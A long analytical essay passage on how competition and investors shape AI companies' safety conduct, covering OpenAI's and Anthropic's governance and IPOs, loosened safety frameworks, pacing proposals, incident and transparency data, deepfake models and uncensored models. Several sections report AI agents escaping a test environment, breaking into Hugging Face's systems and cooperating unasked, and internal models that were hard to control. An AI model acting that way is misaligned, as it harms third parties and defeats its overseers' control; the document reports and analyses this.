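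OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Investors got ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have sued to block the plan, had pressed for the nonprofit to keep this power. Under the terms they obtained, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security, and a foundation committee can halt a release.

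Investors best explain why the limit disappeared, since they named their condition and a date. The nonprofit seems to have stayed in charge mainly because of regulators, with some help from former employees and others who campaigned against the first plan. Competition gave the investors much of their bargaining power, because OpenAI needed their money to keep up with richer rivals such as Google. On paper, OpenAI's directors now have a stricter duty on safety than directors of an ordinary company. It is less certain that they would use it to stop a valuable release, given what happened when an earlier board used its powers in 2023.

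### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of shares

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has been more careful to keep votes away from investors. It is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors can pursue a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects, as well as shareholders' profits, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). That form permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't ensure that they will. Anthropic therefore added a trust whose five members have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, their power would grow until they chose a majority of the board.

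The company set out the current arrangement in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on ordinary shareholder matters | No |
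| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic has warned public shareholders that they will generally be unable to affect any vote. The Class F share follows the public's votes only if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, and it disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

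Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the price on the first day of trading. They have pledged to give 80 percent away, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion. The trustees have no such stake, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty.

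Investors without votes can still influence a company that needs more of their money. Mowshowitz puts the amount Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. To meet them, Anthropic has to grow very quickly or keep raising money. Even managers who never face a shareholder vote have to consider how a slowdown would affect growth and fundraising.

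A company can also lose revenue by enforcing its own rules. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Its revenue in that period was about $33 billion, so those customers supplied between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate gives an idea of how much a company could lose through stricter enforcement, but a breach of the terms isn't necessarily dangerous, and the estimate doesn't mean that Anthropic tolerated the breaches.

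The share structure doesn't protect against rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and the company told investors it would lose to competitors without such AI. It also told them it would admit outside evaluators on its own but wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

### One company lists its shares and the other waits

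Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for them. Anthropic also warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It still raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the sale price (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

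This is good evidence that investors will buy shares in a company that promises to weigh more than profit and gives them almost no say. It is weaker evidence that they value the promise, because they may have bought because half-year revenue had risen fourteenfold and expected the promise to cost them little. Nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the promise.

OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in May 2026, shortly before Anthropic did. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year and said the company had much to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that the state of the markets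 wasn't the reason.

In June, well before Altman gave safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering a delay because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By late October, OpenAI was reportedly raising another $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). The wish for a higher price probably explains why a delay was already an option. Safety may still have decided the matter, because OpenAI had a serious accident that summer. A private company can also slow down without an immediate drop in its share price, though OpenAI's private investors will want a return too.

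### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release if it could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 the company added a clause that lets it adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already contained a similar exception.

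The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. This can be true for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose a rival's careless release creates a 2 percent chance of disaster a year, and each company that then relaxes its own safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. No single company changes the total much, but ten of them double it. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Competition is clearly the explanation for the clause, since it refers to competitors. Its conditions, if OpenAI keeps to them, limit how far the company could relax its safeguards.

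Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place. It now promises to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of those rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

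Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited the lack of government regulation and the difficulty of measuring whether a model had become dangerous. Kaplan named competition as a reason, but nobody has produced evidence that investors asked for the change, although Anthropic had raised $30 billion in the same month and critics could see it as a favour to them. Kaplan's argument fits Gan's model, in which a lab that slows down alone gives up a lot for a fairly small reduction in risk.

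The new condition for a delay is weaker than it may look, because only one company can be in the lead, and it stops leading once a rival catches up. If Anthropic is six months ahead, it can slow down for roughly six months at most. If every lab adopted the same rule, each would slow down when it took the lead while the others kept going. The field would still move forward, and its pace would depend on how quickly followers could catch up.

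### Shorter tests and later documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its own staff and outside groups only days to test some new models for serious risks. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People who knew about the tests blamed the shorter testing time on competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

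Both claims could be correct. A program can try thousands of harmful requests overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month did in 2023. But a program checks only for what it was designed to check for, and testers may need time to find an ability that nobody expected. OpenAI's automated tests also missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update that same month.

Other companies published their safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report some weeks later, explaining that the first version was experimental. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and added one later. Even if the tests were done well and on time, a late document keeps outsiders from checking the results before people start using the model, so they can't reward the more careful company when customers are choosing.

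Competition explains these cases better than investor pressure does, because the advantage of releasing early is beating a particular rival. But the evidence comes mostly from anonymous employees and publication dates, and it doesn't show how much risk the shorter tests added. Companies have also slowed down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That accident best explains the pause, and OpenAI didn't need any rival to agree to it first.

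### A study of "ethics suppression"

Frimpong uses the term "ethics suppression" for the pattern that critics see in such cases, where a company has people and procedures for ethical oversight but they have little influence on decisions. He distinguishes it from "ethics washing", where a company adopts ethical language mainly to improve its image. Under ethics suppression, a review team may be sincere and competent but have too little time for its reviews, or no power to delay a release.

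Frimpong examined Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company policies, public statements, press reports and academic papers. For each company, he assessed its ethics structures, their authority over decisions, the competitive pressure it faced, whether staff could get a concern acted on, and the outcome. All four had visible structures for responsible AI, but he concluded that these had less authority than their visibility suggested and that competition made this worse. He found no company that openly rejected ethics.

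Frimpong's study can't establish that competition was the cause, because he chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies, and he didn't compare them with any that lacked either. A company where ethics staff won every argument was therefore less likely to be included. The timing also weakens his explanation, since his main evidence about Google is the departure of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT started the current race. He accepts that conflict is less visible at Microsoft but still counts the company as an example of competitive pressure.

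He acknowledges that he worked alone, used only public sources and interviewed nobody, so another researcher might have read the same documents differently. The study's verdict is less useful than the question it raises, which is how often a company's ethics team has delayed or changed a release. The answer would help readers judge the team, but companies rarely publish it.

### Rivals who ask for a slowdown

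A total of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Two days after the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *OpenAI is begging for someone to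 slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had cooperated in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

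Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, but made no such commitment to slow down.

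Rivals were unusually friendly in response. Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call the same day (Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms, and said the company now wrote a full safety plan before starting experiments that could make a model much more capable. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but wanted more discussion of the details. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. These replies appear in 吕 (2026), in *保安全还是保速度？* ("Safety or speed?"), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

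Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, reportedly told President Trump by phone at a conference two days later that "we" would not let a slowdown happen. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also expressed doubts. According to 吕, chip makers and investors care more about spending on computing power, while the labs have to deal directly with models that get out of control. This explains Huang's position well, because a slowdown would mean fewer chip orders. It explains Zuckerberg's less well, since Meta also trains large models. A company that is behind has a different reason to oppose a slowdown if it fears that one would keep it from catching up.

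Investors also disliked the idea. AI shares fell in the days after the essay, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He thinks the market's reaction gives companies a strong reason not to slow down, however sincere their leaders are. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, adds that companies preparing to sell shares at high valuations have to keep offering better models to justify them.

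The companies may face a problem of trust rather than the prisoner's dilemma that Martin and 吕 both describe. Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough, evaluators who can confirm that a rival is keeping its word could do much to solve the problem. In a true prisoner's dilemma, evaluators would only reveal cheating, and someone would also have to punish it.

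### Doubts inside the labs and a proposed limit

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

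A company gives up income when it holds back a release, so the report is evidence against the idea that these companies will sell anything they can build. But the company can still use the withheld model to develop the next one. Rivals then can't see how far ahead it is, and Fudenberg and Koh found that this kind of secrecy makes it harder for companies to slow down together.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity as a measure, an idea of Pachocki's.

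Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it gives different labs a single figure to compare on the same text, provided their models divide the text in the same way.

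Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

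The exchange is a sign that the two companies take a common limit seriously, since each gave a competitor something it could use. It also shows that they are far from having one. An agreement needs a measure that tracks danger, that outsiders can check and that labs can't easily get around. If Kaplan is right, perplexity fails at least the last of these tests.

### Do these calls protect the leaders?

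Many people doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told them to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic" and accused them of regulatory capture, or obtaining rules that serve their own interests. Yann LeCun, former head of AI research at Meta, recalled that in 2019 Amodei's team at OpenAI had considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, and said people should laugh now as he had then. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business.

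The fullest version of the charge comes from *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. It points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after details of Anthropic's plan to sell shares became public, and that Anthropic was signing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for computing power. Zhang Xiaorong, an analyst quoted in the article, suggests that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. The newspaper has its own interest in criticizing Amodei, who wants to keep advanced chips from China, but it is right about the contracts and the timing.

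Some of these points are weaker than others. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, which is slower than before but still fast enough that the company had little need for an excuse. The call also made AI shares fall two months before a record share sale, so it seems an unlikely way to help the sale. The employees' statement came out in July, when it was less well timed for that purpose.

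We can't tell whether the companies are sincere from the fact that they kept going at full speed while asking for a slowdown, though it is the strongest reason to doubt them. A company that truly fears disaster would do the same if quitting on its own wouldn't remove the danger, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Like a company that wants only to hold back its rivals, it would ask for a common rule and refuse to slow down alone.

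The content of the rule they ask for is more informative. Suppose outside evaluators and tests cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. A rule that applied to every developer would therefore protect the leaders. Amodei's first step covers only frontier companies, which reduces this concern, though a startup that hopes to become one would eventually have to pay.

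A limit on capability, such as the one OpenAI proposed, affects competition in the opposite way. It stops the leader first, while a company one year behind can keep improving for another year. Leaders who cared only about their position would have little reason to suggest such a limit and more reason to support measures that stop others from catching up. Amodei does support some of these measures, including controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's answers. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His proposal probably reflects both fear of an accident and a wish to stay ahead.

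A company can be sincere and still be the wrong one to write the rule. Amodei suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely police themselves under government supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Mills reports that some evaluators have close ties to the labs and share their funders, which creates a similar problem.

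Companies' public statements show only part of what they ask of governments. Curi and colleagues report that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing and paid their lobbyists to do the opposite. The bills that the labs' lobbyists support or oppose are therefore better evidence of what the companies want than their leaders' essays.

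## Is AI development as a whole paying less attention to ethics?

The field could be paying less attention to ethics in three ways. Developers could be building a smaller share of their systems with care, the number of carelessly built systems could be rising, or the most widely used systems could be behaving worse. As with firms, the number of carelessly built systems can rise while their share falls. Even if their share falls, the public may be worse off if one of them is a chatbot with half of all users.

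The four-step argument about developers and investors implies that the share of careful systems will fall. Nobody has measured that share, because doing so would require sampling from all AI systems and finding out how their makers built them. The available figures measure related things, and some have serious flaws.

### Recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI, it lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022. Human editors check each case, so the records are fairly reliable, but the database favours English-language news and prominent events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second monitor, which automatically searches news in many languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.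 Both totals have risen sharply, but they rely on news coverage, so they would also rise if journalists simply wrote more about AI.

The use of AI has also grown. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years. Incidents in the database rose by 55 percent that year. The number of incidents per use would have stayed the same if use also rose by 55 percent, and fallen by about 22 percent if use doubled. No count of use is good enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

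A Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey of business leaders avoids part of this problem because it collects answers about each organisation separately. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent of the organisations reported an AI incident. Among those that did, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, and the share that called their response excellent fell from 28 to 18 percent. The figures for this group come from a small part of the sample, and some organisations may not notice or admit their incidents.

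Many incidents also have little to do with careless developers. In 2025, criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to get money from his fans, and AI-assisted copies of a bankrupt shop's website to steal card details. By contrast, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025 shortly after xAI chose to relax its safety filters. Although the rising number of incidents is good evidence that AI is causing more harm in total, it is weak evidence that developers are taking less care.

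### What developers disclose

Developers often publish their models' scores on benchmarks, standard tests that let outsiders compare models. Stanford HAI checked which scores developers had published for seven well-known models on nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of responsible AI, which cover subjects such as bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for ability but only 5 of 63 for responsible AI, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI had found a similar gap in the two previous years, so although reporting on responsible AI is poor, it hasn't clearly become worse.

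A company that reports no score may still have tested its model, since the labs run their own safety tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some ethical qualities are also hard to measure with one test, because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. This difficulty is a weaker reason for leaving out tests of how models handle harmful requests, which apply to almost any chatbot.

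The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, and concludes that the earlier progress has been reversed.

Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in method. For the first edition, the researchers collected what companies had already published. For the second, they asked companies to send in reports, in which each company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 questions on average. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that scores rose in every area, most of all for the data, labour and computing power behind the models. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions and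 added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

The new companies explain only part of the fall, because six companies in both of the last two editions lost 15.5 points on average. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. But Mistral and Meta account for 71 percent of the points these six lost, and Mistral didn't submit a report in 2025, so the researchers had to find the information themselves. The index is stronger evidence of a large increase in secrecy at a few companies than of one across the whole industry. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

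A company can also be open about a careless product or secretive about a careful one, so the index doesn't measure care itself.

### Research and company policies

Stanford HAI counted 329 papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences in 2019, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Papers on security and safety grew by 23 percent in the last year and are now the largest group. At the four general AI conferences among the six, however, responsible AI has made up about 8 percent of papers since 2019, apart from a temporary rise to 13 percent at one of them. Research on responsible AI is therefore growing, but only as fast as the rest of the field.

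Stanford HAI found the papers by searching for keywords, so its count can include papers with little bearing on harm and miss relevant ones that use other terms. The count also leaves out research that companies keep private. A steady share is some evidence against a general decline in attention to ethics, but many of these researchers work at universities, where investors have less influence.

Businesses have adopted more rules. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. The answers also show which risks the organisations were actively trying to reduce:

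| Risk | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 53% | 61% |
| Breaking regulations | 50% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 46% | 44% |
| Equity and fairness | 29% | 22% |
| Results that nobody can explain | 26% | 23% |

Work on preventing inaccurate results and cyberattacks increased, while fewer organisations worked on preventing unfair treatment. Inaccurate results and cyberattacks cost a business money, but unfair treatment mostly hurts other people, such as a loan applicant who is wrongly refused. One would expect this pattern if firms pay for precautions that protect themselves. An overall figure for "responsible AI" would not show the difference.

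Confirming the pattern would take more than two years of data. The smaller changes could be chance, the answers are self-reported, and the survey left out China. Many respondents also use AI that other companies built, so their answers don't directly measure what developers do.

### Image models of real people

Much of the most careless development happens outside the large companies. Anyone with a good home computer can adjust an open-weight image model to produce pictures of a particular person and share the result online. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 such models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times.

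The first of these models appeared in November 2022. The pace of uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model that was good and easy to adjust. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400 models. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 models from Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96 percent depicted women. On Hugging Face, developers describe their models on pages called model cards, which are meant to set out a model's purpose and limits. None of the cards the researchers examined mentioned the depicted person's consent.

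Not all of these models are for sexual images, and the tag is only a rough guide to how people use them. But many had labels such as "sexy", and some depicted people who were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

The makers of these models earned almost nothing. Civitai's users can tip each other in a virtual currency, and all 34,439 models had received about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents each. Half of the 2,804 people who uploaded them had shared only one. The makers were meeting a demand, and perhaps enjoying the attention, but few can have expected to profit. Nobody had to fund their work either, so investors looking for a high return can't have caused this directly.

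Civitai lets users offer payment for a model or image they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests and found 323 for images of real people. Civitai had raised more than $5 million from investors, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Companies also paid to train the underlying models, which a hobbyist couldn't afford to do. Investment therefore helped make this harm cheap to cause, even though the people who did the last step worked for little or nothing.

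In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new laws in the United States and Europe, and that its payment processors had also been pressing it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then coordinated to copy more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recounts that some stayed there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. The copies amount to about 15 percent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban probably made most of these models harder to find.

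For a broader count in May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models that their makers advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting copies and versions separately. About three quarters were for sexual content, much of which is legal in many countries, and 935 were for images of real people. The difference between that 935 and the earlier count of 34,439 doesn't show a decline, because Wang and colleagues searched for a list of keywords and kept only models that openly advertised a harmful use, whereas the earlier count included everything with a certain tag. Of all the models they found, 12 percent were still available through an archive after the original site had banned them.

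Hugging Face also hosts small apps, called Spaces, that let people use a model without downloading it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the model's output. Of the requests that the group monitored, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The group was investigating this kind of abuse, so its sample may not be typical of the site, but the findings show that some widely used tools have almost no safeguards.

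### Language models without their safety training

People also remove the safety training from open-weight language models, so that the models no longer refuse harmful requests. Between January 2024 and March 2026, at least 1,055 developers published 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, and others repackaged them into 8,164 copies, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Developers produced about 89 new models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that, once a new tool had made the work much easier.

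The number of careless or harmful models is clearly rising, but their share may still be small. The originals and copies make up about 0.6 percent of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend a model of this kind, about one for every 700 public projects that GitHub found using a toolkit for language models. These comparisons are rough because 10a Labs counted files and projects, not how often people used them.

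Some developers remove safeguards for harmless reasons, such as a model's refusal to help with a violent novel or a security test. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the GitHub projects as plainly malicious and the rest, including many for processing documents, as ambiguous. But a low share of plainly malicious projects is only partly reassuring, because a single attack could do great damage.

As with the image models, money explains only some of this activity. Sixty-one percent of the developers published just one altered model, which looks more like a hobby than a business. However, one commercial service paid for a custom model and sells access to it. The sudden growth after November 2025 came from a drop in the skill required, which explains it without any change in investors' behaviour.

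### More safeguards in the most widely used models

The major families of open-weight language models now typically come with safety training, as 10a Labs points out, so developers who don't want it have to remove it. Many products also inherit some protection from the models they run on. The leading labs have published frameworks that make a model's release depend on how dangerous it is, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened parts of theirs.

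Testing has spread too. Wan and colleagues found that companies now generally publish some evaluations of their main models' abilities and risks. But many give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model trained on the test questions can look better than it is.

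A test by the firm Artificial Analysis gives some direct evidence of how leading models behave. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The spring figures below come from Stanford HAI, and the autumn ones from Artificial Analysis (October and November 2026):

| Company | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
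|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 89% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 61% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |

All three companies' models began admitting ignorance more often while competition between the companies was intense. This is the opposite of the third kind of drift, in which the most widely used systems behave worse. But the improvement was measured over only about half a year, and customers have good reason to want models that admit ignorance. It is also only one quality, and a model that improves on it can still flatter its users.

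Other tests are less encouraging. In one described by Stanford HAI, researchers sent 368 emotional or personal prompts to four models. The models more often encouraged the user to treat them as a companion than set limits, for example by suggesting that the user talk to a person. The researchers tested each model only once, so their results don't show a trend. Stanford HAI also cites research in which improving one quality, such as safety, worsened another, such as accuracy. A single score for "ethical behaviour" could therefore rise or fall depending on which qualities it included.

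### What experts expected in 2020

In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology developers, business leaders, researchers and activists whether most AI systems would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good" by 2030. Of the 602 respondents, 68 percent said no and 32 percent said yes (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021, *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*).

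The pessimists gave reasons similar to the four-step argument. They expected competing businesses to pursue profit and governments to pursue control, and they thought rivalry between the United States and China would matter more than ethics. Many also doubted that people could agree on what counts as ethical AI. Some optimists expected markets and courts to drive out the worst systems.

These answers are opinions from a group that the organisers chose, not a random sample, and they don't imply a 68 percent probability. The question will also be hard to settle in 2030, because the answer depends on what counts as employing ethical principles. Most organisations in the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey already qualify if a written policy is enough, but probably few do if the principles must put the public good ahead of profit.

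One participant, former Wikimedia Foundation general counsel Mike Godwin, made a more specific forecast. He expected public abuses of AI to lead to a patchwork of limits on particular uses, with everything else left unrestricted. This is close to what happened with models of real people on Civitai.

### How experts rate the danger of competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own.

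One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and use AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the experts gave a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments continued as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance of mass death.

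Competition also overlaps with the other risks because it is mainly a cause of harm. If a company rushed out a model that someone used for a huge cyberattack, the attack would fit at least two categories. This overlap may help explain why competition wasn't among the five most common choices when the experts picked their three greatest worries from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 percent of the experts choosing them.

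The experts may be more worried than most people who know the field. Many volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, and they rated severity only for risks in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than forecasters with good track records. The experts rated the danger of competition over the next five years, so their answers don't show whether developers care less about ethics than they used to.

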